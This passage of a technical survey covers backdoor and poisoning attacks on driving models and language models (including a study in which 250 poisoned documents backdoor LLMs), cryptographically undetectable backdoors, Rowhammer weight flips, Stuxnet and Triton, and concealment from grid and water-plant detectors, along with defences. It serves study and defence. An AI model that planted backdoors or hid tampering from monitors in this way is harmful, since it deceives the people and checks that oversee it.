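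The attack also worked on a detector that combined LiDAR with camera images, even though Chaturvedi and colleagues had not altered the images. It had a 96% success rate at shrinking boxes. Its success rate at making the car disappear was 58%, compared with 95% for one of the LiDAR-only detectors. The camera may have made the car harder to hide, but sensor fusion cannot be relied on to correct a fault that the whole model has learned.

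Vision-language models receive text as well as images, so an attacker can place triggers in both. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a model that answers questions about the views from six cameras. The trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a question in Chinese instead of English. With 2.5% of the training samples poisoned, the attack succeeded 75% of the time, and with 10% it always succeeded.

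Most of this success came from the change of language. Averaged over three poisoning levels, graffiti alone succeeded 30% of the time on the smaller version of the model and 12% on the larger one, while the Chinese question alone succeeded 85% and 95% of the time. A roadside attacker can't change the language in which a car's software queries its model, so the combined figures greatly overstate the threat from graffiti. Before averaging, every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test with only 20 triggered samples.

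A backdoor can also delay a correct answer. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) overlaid faint reflections on 10% of the training images and put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answer in the labels. The trigger produced the passage in 0–46% of cases, depending on the model, the reflected object and the text. In one example, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. This delay is modest compared with those that printed signs have caused in unpoisoned models.

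### Share or number?

If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, larger datasets are harder to poison. An attacker who needed 0.5% of ten million recordings would have to plant 50,000. If the attack needs a fixed number of planted recordings, a larger dataset doesn't offer this protection and gives the attacker more opportunities to contribute.

Whether a poisoning attack on a language model works depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than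 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the text in the largest model's training data. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The number of poisoned samples also determined whether the attack worked when the researchers fine-tuned models that had already been trained.

None of the works discussed here includes the equivalent experiment on a driving model. Those that vary the share of poisoned samples do so within a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned samples rises with the share. The table gives approximate numbers calculated from the dataset sizes.

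| Experiment | Poisoned share | Poisoned samples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection, urban roads (Liao and colleagues) | 10% | 8,800 | 67–76% |
| Lane detection, motorways (Liao and colleagues) | 10% | 360 | 81–95% |
| LiDAR, shrunken boxes, one detector (Chaturvedi and colleagues) | 5% | 190 | 70% |
| The same detector (Chaturvedi and colleagues) | 15% | 560 | 94% |
| LiDAR, pedestrians and cyclists turned into cars (Parsons and Li) | 0.5% | 16 | 73% |

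A few hundred poisoned samples, and perhaps as few as 16, can be enough for datasets of several thousand. The two lane-detection results show that more poisoned samples do not guarantee more success, but the urban scenes were also more varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of samples. The finding for text may not carry over fully to driving. A model may need more examples to learn a cone as a trigger, because a cone looks different in every photograph while a trigger phrase is always identical. Until someone tests this, carmakers have no good reason to assume that a huge dataset will weaken the attack.

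### What the defences miss

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each sample came from and who has changed it. Developers can support the record with digital signatures and with hashes, short codes computed from a file that no longer match if anyone alters the file. These checks work only if people use them. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found 22 model descriptions linked from a popular online collection that gave no hash. Another model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The mismatch probably had an innocent cause, but an attacker's change could also have gone unnoticed. Provenance also cannot detect deception that happens before the data is recorded. For example, if a survey car records an object that an attacker planted, the recording is still authentic and its hash is correct.

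Outlier removal discards samples that differ from the rest of their class. Some methods compare the activity that samples cause inside a trained network, where poisoned stop signs may form their own cluster. Parsons and Li argue, without having tested it, that this works poorly for driving scenes, because one scan contains many objects and the trigger affects only a small part of the total activity.

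Liao and colleagues tested whether general-purpose tools could find their poisoned images. Three detectors of manipulated images each flagged fewer than 3% of them, although one of the three caught 59% of the images from an earlier, cruder attack on urban scenes. A vision-language model asked to look for anomalies flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. Mud and cones are normal on roads, so a filter that removed every poisoned image would probably also remove useful training data.

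A trigger search examines the finished model instead of the data. For each class, the defender computes the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, that pattern may be a trigger. The method suits classifiers that give one label per image. A driving detector outputs a varying number of boxes, and its backdoor may shrink a box or shift a lane without changing any label, so the defender would have to guess the type of failure before searching for the trigger. A trigger that combines an image with a change of language would be even harder to find.

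Retraining on clean data weakens a backdoor but may not remove it. Liao and colleagues retrained one poisoned lane detector for 50 passes through clean data, and the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor in a language model. The decline may be slow partly because clean data contain no examples of the trigger with a correct label, so retraining does little to correct the model's response to it.

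Pruning, which removes units that seem to serve the backdoor, did not solve the problem either. When Liao and colleagues removed 50 of the 512 units in the detector's last convolutional layer, the attack's success rate hardly changed. Removing 400 cut it to 16%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 21%. Training a new model from scratch would get rid of the backdoor if the developers first found and removed the poisoned samples.

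## What happens when the attacker alters the code or the weights?

Even if the training data are clean, an attacker can corrupt a model's logic by changing the program that trains it, replacing the finished model file, breaking into the car's computer or disturbing the memory chips that hold the weights while the car is being driven. These attacks occur at different stages from development to driving, and a defence at one stage often does not protect the next.

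### Training code

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted backdoors by changing only the code that computes the loss. Honest code computes *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) for an image *x* with the correct label *y*. The altered code also makes a temporary copy of the image, adds the trigger to get *x*′, and computes a second loss with the attacker's label *y*\*. Training then minimises

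*a* · *L*( *f*(*x*), *y* ) + *b* · *L*( *f*(*x*′), *y*\* )

where *a* and *b* set the balance between the two goals. The total is low only if the model is right about ordinary images and wrong in the intended way about images with the trigger. The copies disappear after each step, so anyone who inspects the training set finds only genuine images with correct labels. The attacker never needs to see the data or the finished model.

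Training programs usually draw on many open-source libraries, and a developer can import altered loss code along with the rest. Code review is the obvious defence because a loss function is often short enough to read in full, but reviewers also have to cover every library, each new version, and compiled parts they cannot easily read.

Reproducible training adds a second check. Another team reruns the training with the same data and settings on its own copy of the code, then compares the weights. Any difference points to tampering, provided both teams force their processors to add numbers in the same order, because different orders produce different rounding errors. The check takes a lot of computation for a large model, and it fails if both teams use the same altered library. It also fails if the attacker chose the random numbers that training starts from, because an exact rerun then reproduces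 the backdoor.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test will find it. The trainer delivers a classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Someone with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor.

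One construction can hide a change in any model, but only from testers who are limited to submitting inputs and observing the answers. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with the matching public key. The trainer adds a component that checks an inconspicuous part of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers, for a valid signature and changes the answer if there is one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. But a tester who can read the weights may notice the extra component.

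The other constructions withstand testers who have all the weights and the training data. The clearest uses random Fourier features, a method in which the model first computes many cosines of the input and then combines them:

*s*(*x*) = Σ *c*ᵢ · cos( 2π(**g**ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ) )

The sign of *s* is the answer. An honest trainer draws the directions **g**ᵢ at random and trains only the factors *c*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret pattern **k** and draws directions for which **g**ᵢ · **k** is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding **k** to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, all the terms change sign, and so does the answer. The directions look like ordinary random draws to anyone who does not know **k**.

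The dishonest trainer uses the algorithm and data the customer ordered and tampers only with the random numbers, so rerunning the training with the same numbers reveals nothing. The result also limits what robustness tests can establish. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could use it to produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one.

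### Do the assumptions still hold?

These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. The signature construction needs a secure signature scheme. The Fourier construction relies on Continuous Learning With Errors, which is essentially the task of telling directions with a hidden regularity from random ones. This task is hard if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer of standard units. It relies on the planted clique problem, the task of finding a group of fully interconnected nodes hidden in a random network.

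In November 2026, Anthropic released a new quantum algorithm for attacking lattices. It does not appear to weaken the Fourier backdoor, which relies on Continuous Learning With Errors and therefore on unstructured lattices. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm exploits the algebraic structure that only some lattices have. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack of any kind for ordinary computers. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical basis of unstructured-lattice cryptography. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the attack gains its advantage only on structured lattices far larger than those in use.

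Nobody has refuted the planted clique assumption either. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that nobody knows an efficient way to find a hidden clique much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes.

It is less clear whether signatures are secure. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. If a common signature scheme is among the weak algorithms, a backdoor built on it might become detectable. The attacker could build the next backdoor on a different scheme, because the construction works with any secure signature scheme.

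### From theorem to working model

The proofs of undetectability against testers who can read the weights covered only networks with a single hidden layer and random weights from a known distribution. The weights of a pretrained model follow no known distribution, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), so there is no clear standard for what a clean model should look like. The same paper extends the approach to pretrained image classifiers with many layers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends it to both convolutional networks and transformers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the original Fourier construction.

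The Fourier backdoor may give the attacker less of an advantage than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples in the same model than the trainer's. Their own backdoor gives its owner a large, provable advantage, and even someone with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of distinguishing the altered model from an honest one. But it lets the owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. It also requires a first layer of fixed random weights, which a typical driving network lacks because ordinary training adjusts that layer.

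An attacker who can only supply falsely labelled training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy, as *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves. If training can learn the trigger rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it that way. The cryptographic constructions avoid this dilemma by using the random numbers or the weights, so they belong to logic corruption. The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get before an attack.

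Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three remedies that don't require detecting the backdoor. The customer can supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof is little help if the customer also relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm. Further training by the customer might disrupt a backdoor, but the signature-based kind can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a trigger if the customer knows how large the trigger may be. However, an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare a larger trigger, and adding enough noise to neutralise that trigger may ruin the classifier.

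### Model files

A malicious model file can do harm before anyone runs the model. Python's traditional format for saved objects, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and a program that loads the file carries out those instructions. Someone who publishes a model in this format can include commands that run when a developer loads the file, with that developer's access rights. From there, the attacker may be able to reach the training code, other models or the system that prepares updates for cars.

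Developers can avoid this by using formats that store only numbers and their names, or by opening unfamiliar files on an isolated machine. Even in a safe format, the numbers may contain a backdoor. Some models also come with code that defines their architecture, and that code needs the same review as any other. If a file's hash matches the published one, this shows only that the file is the one its publisher described.

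### Updates and control units

Carmakers send new software and models to cars over the air, so one altered update could reach a whole fleet. The main defence is a digital signature. The manufacturer signs each update, and the car installs it only if the signature is valid. This stops an attacker who controls the network or a download server, but not one who steals the signing key or alters the model before the manufacturer signs it. An old update with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the car has to refuse versions older than the one it is running.

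If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed affect a signature scheme that a carmaker uses, an attacker who rediscovered them might be able to forge updates. The companies' statement does not mention cars. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but cars stay in use for many years. Ryan notes that some systems have begun to sign software with ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends designing systems so that operators can replace a cryptographic scheme quickly. Replacing a scheme will be difficult in any car whose chips have the old one built in.

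Secure boot applies the signature check every time the car's computer starts. A small program fixed in the chip verifies the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on. Altered software will fail to start. A model stored in a file that this chain doesn't check remains exposed. Secure boot also cannot stop an intruder who exploits a bug after the computer has started.

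Such an intruder does not need to alter the model. Tencent Keen Security Lab's 2019 report, which described the misleading lane stickers, also explained how the lab took control of the Autopilot computer in a Tesla and steered the car with a game controller. The lab changed the steering commands as they left the computer, so a correct output from the model would have made no difference. Attackers have altered the commands of industrial controllers in a similar way. Signing the messages between the car's computers would not have helped, because the compromised computer was the legitimate sender. The steering unit could still reject commands that are implausible at the current speed, but the attacker could send any command within its limits.

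### Why one bit can matter

While a car is driving, its model's weights are stored in working memory as bits. Signed updates and secure boot don't protect against an attacker who can change some of these bits, because both check the software before it runs.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. A common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent *E* and 23 for a fraction *F*, and represents the number

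(−1)^sign · 2^(*E* − 127) · (1 + *F*)

A weight of 0.5 has an *E* of 126 and an *F* of 0. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises *E* to 254 and the weight to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A single weight of that size can overwhelm everything else in its layer. Flipping the last fraction bit instead would change the 0.5 by only about one eight-millionth of its value.

Many models in small computers store their weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead, multiplied by a common scale. The top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The number 64 is stored as 01000000. Flipping the top bit gives 11000000, which is −128 + 64 = −64. This reverses the weight's sign, but a single flip can change the stored number by at most 128, so these models withstand random flips much better.

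An attacker can cause such flips from software, without opening the machine. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the computer refreshes every charge many times a second. Repeatedly reading one row of cells makes the charges in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory that it has no permission to write to. Most current chips of the common DDR4 type have a countermeasure that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows, but researchers have found ways around it.

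### The number of flips

Early attacks aimed to plant a backdoor with as few bit flips as possible. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the TBT attack took 84 flips on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and its successor ProFlip took 12. In 2025, OneFlip needed only one flip in a model with 32-bit weights.

An attack that needs few bit flips can still be hard, because the attacker can't flip just any bit. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from chip to chip. Hammering a row also flips other vulnerable cells in it. When the group ran OneFlip on three memory modules, these extra flips did little harm on the first. On the third, the attack succeeded only 66.7% of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean images dropped from about 90% to 64.2%, which a user would probably notice.

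In ROBBIN, by contrast, the attacker first maps which bits flip on the particular machine, then builds the backdoor from all of them, including the side effects. The number of flips went up again, to between 70 and 434 for the 8-bit models, but the results hardly varied between modules. The backdoor worked about 90% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 83%, compared with 90–94% before the attack.

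The flips account for only part of that 90%, and much of the effect was ordinary evasion. The trigger was a patch covering about a tenth of the image, which the researchers had optimised to mislead the model. When they kept the ResNet-20 model out of vulnerable memory, the patch alone still succeeded 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the attack to a chip whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. A program on the main processor corrupted the weights, and the graphics processor then used them. Across six combinations of model and number format, the backdoor succeeded 88.9% of the time on average, with 86.3% accuracy on clean images. The attack took between 70 and 1,701 flips. The attacker also had to pause the victim's program twice at exactly the right moments, which an unprivileged program normally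 cannot do to another user's software.

### Flips without knowing the weights

These backdoor attacks require the attacker to know every weight. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes CoarseHammer, an attack that removes this requirement but has the simpler goal of making the model useless rather than planting a backdoor.

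The attack exploits the few parameters that 8-bit models store in 32 bits, such as the constant that each unit adds to its sum. Flipping bit number *k* of a whole number changes it by 2^*k* steps, which is at most 128 for an 8-bit weight but up to about two billion for a 32-bit constant, although the constant's steps are smaller. In the image classifier ResNet18, a random flip in one of the 32-bit parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with a median of zero for a flip in the 8-bit weights.

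Almost any bit flip among the precise parameters works, so the attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its parameter values. Further training by the victim doesn't change which parameters to target. On a real server, the attack reduced ten models, including four language models, to a median accuracy within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 13.4%. The attack took about half a minute, and in fewer than 3% of cases it crashed the victim's program instead of degrading the model.

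| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBBIN (August 2026) | Intel desktop, three DDR4 modules | A program on the same machine; the full model | Backdoor works about 90% of the time |
| BridgeHammer (November 2026) | Intel desktop chip with built-in graphics, DDR4 | The same, plus the ability to pause the victim's program | Backdoor works 88.9% of the time |
| CoarseHammer (late 2026) | Intel server, two DDR4 modules | A program on the same machine; the architecture only | Accuracy close to guessing |

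None of the three groups tested an automotive computer. Wang and colleagues list tests on NVIDIA's Jetson, a family of small computers for robots and other devices, as future work. Moving from a desktop to a car is a large step because all three attacks need a hostile program running on the same computer as the model. That is a natural assumption for a rented cloud server but not for a driving computer, though it would become more plausible if a car ran downloaded apps and driving software on one chip. The attacker must also map the weak cells of each machine separately, so unlike a malicious update, the attack does not spread to a fleet by itself.

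### Protecting weights in memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data, which usually let it correct one flipped bit per block and detect two. This defeats scattered flips, but three or more in the same block may go unnoticed or lead to a false correction. Abumandour and colleagues cite a 2019 demonstration of Rowhammer flips on memory with error correction. The specification for newer DDR5 memory includes counters that track how often the computer activates each row. These should make the attack harder, but older cars would need new hardware to benefit.

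A checksum can reveal flips that the memory itself does not detect. Wang and colleagues computed a hash of all the weights just before the model started work and compared it with a reference value. This detected their attack and took 2 milliseconds for the smallest model and 206 milliseconds for one with 24 megabytes of weights. At that speed, checking a model with a gigabyte of weights would take around nine seconds. That is acceptable when the car starts but too slow to repeat for every camera frame, and a single check at startup misses later flips. The car could check a small part of the weights at a time while driving, but a corrupted part would stay in use until it was checked.

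The check also has to cover every parameter. Several published defences protect only the weights that earlier attacks would target, and Abumandour and colleagues point out that this leaves out the 32-bit constants. Limiting the values inside the network did not reduce their attack's success. A design that takes each answer from a randomly chosen layer raised the median number of bit flips needed for ResNet18 only from four to six.

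Other defences avoid storing the model in vulnerable memory. When Roy and colleagues excluded all the vulnerable areas they had mapped, accuracy on clean images returned to 91% and only the effect of the patch remained. The share of memory that had to be excluded ranged from 7% to 61%, depending on the module. Systems that physically separate the memory of different programs would stop all three attacks. One such system, Citadel, uses about 7% more memory on average.

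The bit flips exist only in working memory, so reloading the model from storage removes both the flips and the evidence of them. An investigator who restarted a car's computer after a crash would find the correct weights, and could prove tampering only if the car had logged a failed check or saved a copy of its memory.

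## How do these attacks work against power grids and industrial plants?

Attackers who target a power grid or a factory usually work through its computer network instead of placing objects in front of a sensor. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the plant's control logic and falsified its inputs at the same time.

### Stuxnet and Triton

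The plant enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors can break if the gas pressure or the speed gets too high. Industrial controllers, small computers that read sensors and operate valves and motors, kept the pressure and speed within limits. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attacks on these controllers.

In the earlier attack, Stuxnet's code inserted itself between a controller's legitimate program and the sensors and valves. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, replayed them in a loop and closed valves to raise the pressure. The legitimate program kept running, but it received only the recording, and its commands no longer took effect. The operators' screens and any alarm software also received the recording. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear out the rotors gradually, because destroying hundreds of centrifuges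 at once would have exposed the attack.

A later version, from 2009, raised the rotor speed by about a third for 15 minutes, and a month later it slowed the rotors almost to a standstill before speeding them up again. Langner found that this version did not replay recorded readings, although many accounts say it did. Instead, it suspended the legitimate program, so the last normal speed stayed in the controller's memory, where any monitoring software would have read it.

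How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, reports a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010. It directly affected at least 11 cascades, the groups in which the plant ran its centrifuges. But up to 10% of these centrifuges failed each year in normal operation, and Langner points out that the 2009 problems could have had another cause.

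The Triton attack of 2017 targeted safety controllers, which shut a plant down in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the office network of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East to the plant network, then to the safety system. The code they added to the controllers' memory could have prevented an emergency shutdown, but bugs in it caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down safely.

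Neither attack involved machine learning. The controllers ran ordinary programs, and the attackers replaced or added code. Researchers have since proposed machine-learning models to detect such attacks from sensor readings, and attackers could try to fool these models.

### False readings that agree with each other

Stuxnet hid its effects by replaying old readings. An attacker can also calculate false readings that fit the current situation, and the clearest example comes from power grids.

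A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network, such as the voltage angle at each node, from many slightly inaccurate meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the full version of a paper from 2009, use the standard linear model

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the unknown state and *e* is the meter error. The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state, and follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more readings than unknowns, so the estimator looks for the state *x̂* that fits them best. It then computes the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, which measures how far the readings are from what that state would produce. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the control centre treats some of the readings as bad.

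Suppose an attacker adds an error of the form *Hc*, where *c* is any change in the state. The best-fitting state is then *x̂* + *c*, and the difference between readings and fit is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The estimate is wrong by *c*, but the residual is the same as before the attack, so the test cannot detect the attack however low its threshold is.

For example, in a grid with one unknown quantity, three equally accurate meters measure that quantity and each reads 10. The estimate is their average, which is also 10.

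| Change | Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Add 2 to one meter | 12, 10, 10 | 10.67 | 1.63 |
| Add 2 to all three | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0 |

Changing one meter's reading moves the estimate only a little and makes the readings inconsistent, while changing all three moves it by the full 2 and keeps them consistent. The frustum attack on camera-LiDAR fusion uses the same principle, since its false points match the camera image.

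In a real grid, each state variable affects only some of the meters, so the attacker needs to alter only those. In a simulated grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter could usually introduce a chosen error into one state variable by altering 10 meters. An attacker who can't choose which meters to control may need far more. With *m* meters and *n* state variables, success is certain only for an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters, which means all three in the small example and over 800 in the simulated grid.

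The attacker also has to know *H*, which changes whenever equipment fails or goes out of service for maintenance. Normally only control centres have the current version. Many meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators might notice an implausible estimate. The linear model is an approximation, but the attack also works with the exact non-linear equations. If *h*(*x*) gives the readings that a state *x* would produce, the attacker adds the error *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*).

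### Learned detectors in the grid

Because the residual test cannot detect these attacks, researchers trained neural networks to recognise them. Like image classifiers, these networks are vulnerable to small perturbations computed from their gradients. However, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) note in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that a perturbation used against a grid must make the network miss the attack without creating a residual that the older test would detect.

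Attackers can also use neural networks to carry out the attack without knowing *H*. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on a 300-node grid in which the attacker could read and alter 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the sensors. The attacker's model learned from past readings roughly how power flows relate to voltages, and used this to choose alterations that looked normal.

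On average across these four cases, the attack evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time and two versions of the residual test 83% and 86% of the time. The average includes the unrealistic case of full control, so it probably overstates the success of an attacker who controls few sensors. The altered readings satisfied the laws of power flow only approximately. They may also be inconsistent with readings that the attacker could not alter, as in the example where only one of three meters changed.

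*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) tested false readings designed to be consistent with a power grid's physics and found that they passed a learned detector even more often than the classical residual test. The learned detector measured how well it could reconstruct the readings from patterns in past data, without using the physical equations. Both tests raised alarms less often for the false readings than they should for genuine ones.

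False readings that fit this well may be detectable because they fit too closely. Real meters rarely agree exactly, because each has its own random error. A neural network trained to reproduce past readings learns the predictable part and averages out the random error, so its false readings can agree more closely than real ones would. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, used this difference to detect three published attacks in simulated grids with 14 and 118 nodes. The standard residual test caught 1–5% of the false readings, about the same as its false alarm rate. A test that also flagged unusually small residuals caught 89–99%, with a false alarm rate of about 4%.

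The improvement depends on the attack replacing all the readings with artificial ones, as these three do. An attacker who adds *Hc* to the real readings keeps their noise, so the residual is as large as usual and the new test fails too. An attacker who knew about the test might also add artificial noise, but Liu, Wu and Liu did not investigate this. When they simulated less regular meter noise, the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to between 70% and 88%.

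Operators can also use devices on some lines to adjust reactance, an electrical property that affects how much power flows along a line. This changes *H*, so an attack computed for the old *H* no longer fits. If a hidden change made the third meter in the small example read 10% more than the others, adding 2 to all three would leave a residual of 0.16 instead of zero, which is still small enough to be lost in meter noise.

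Chen and colleagues therefore combined such changes with a group of ten neural detectors that vote. In a simulated 14-node grid, the vote alone caught 94.2% of attacks designed to evade the original detector. Adding changes in reactance increased this to over 99% and raised generation costs by only 0.1%. Changes in reactance without the vote also caught over 99%, but they had to be larger and raised costs by 1.6%. These results assume the attacker knows the old grid and detector but has not yet learned the new ones.

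### Hiding an attack on a water plant

Water plants have no single matrix that relates all their readings, so many detectors learn the relations from data. A common type is the autoencoder, a neural network trained only on data from normal operation to compress the readings and then reconstruct them. If the reconstruction differs too much from the actual readings, the detector raises an alarm.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues tried to hide physical attacks from such a detector. They used data from WADI, a small but real water distribution system in Singapore, and BATADAL, a simulated network. The table shows the share of attack data the detector flagged before and after the attacker altered the readings.

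| Data and method | Sensors altered | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI, replay of earlier readings | All 82 | 68% | 7% |
| WADI, attacker knows the detector | 4 of 82 | 68% | 12% |
| WADI, attacker does not know the detector | Those on one controller | 68% | 36% |
| BATADAL, replay of earlier readings | All 43 | 60% | 0% |
| BATADAL, attacker does not know the detector | All 43 | 60% | 14% |

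Replaying all the readings works well because they come from a real, normal day and obey the laws of physics. Replaying only some of them can make the attack easier to detect. If a replayed tank level rises while an unaltered flow meter shows no water coming in, the contradiction is suspicious. In the simulated network, replay triggered more alarms than no concealment unless the attacker controlled about 95% of the sensors. The effect was weaker in the WADI data, where replaying readings from a few well-chosen sensors could help the attacker.

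The other methods avoid most contradictions without using physical equations. An attacker who knows the detector adjusts the readings until the reconstruction error is low enough to avoid detection. An attacker who doesn't know the detector trains an autoencoder on normal data and uses it to make suspicious readings look normal. In both cases, the altered readings match the physics only as well as a neural network has learned it, so a check based on the actual equations might still catch them.

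Erba and colleagues also ran their attacks live on WADI. The detector flagged four of five physical manipulations when the attacker did not hide them, and none when the attacker altered the sensor readings to hide them. The test assumed that the attacker controlled all the sensors, so it showed that the method is fast enough to use live, but not that an intruder with access to one controller would succeed as often.

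Other detectors have had similar problems. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites work by Zizzo and colleagues on SWaT, a water treatment testbed, in which altering an average of 2.87 out of 12 sensors hid real attacks from a neural detector. Detectors also make mistakes when nobody tries to evade them. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that its detector scored 0.83 out of 1 on SWaT and 0.62 on WADI, using a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. The WADI score was the highest among the methods compared.

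### How much physical laws restrict an attacker

A defender can check readings against rules that must always hold, called invariants. For example, a pipe can't deliver more water than enters it. The attacker then has to find readings that deceive the model and satisfy the rules. *ConAML* (2020) showed that flow readings on SWaT could be altered within such limits and still pass a learned detector.

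Invariants can also make poisoning harder. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) studied water plants that train a shared detector, where one participant contributes false data so that the detector learns to ignore an attack. Forcing the false data to satisfy the invariants distorted that data and weakened the poisoning, but the detector still learned to ignore the attack.

Some attacks change the timing rather than the sensor values. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a liquid-mixing system from industrial equipment and trained an attacking program by trial and error. The program learned when to cause small disturbances that would lower the product's quality and wear out the machinery without triggering an alarm. Such an attack can slowly shift what counts as normal, much as a carry-off attack shifts the position a receiver calculates from satellite signals.

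Pasikhani and colleagues tested five types of neural detector. The share of attacks the detectors caught fell by 17–28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, by 29–69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. They did not test detectors based on invariants, so their results do not show whether physical checks would have helped.

### Differences from vehicles

Plant operators can check sensor readings against physical laws, such as the equations that relate flows and voltages in a grid. Carmakers mostly lack this advantage, because no equation relates the pixels of a stop sign to its meaning. The closest equivalent in a car is to check sensors against each other, for example by comparing the motion measured by LiDAR with readings from the inertial sensors.

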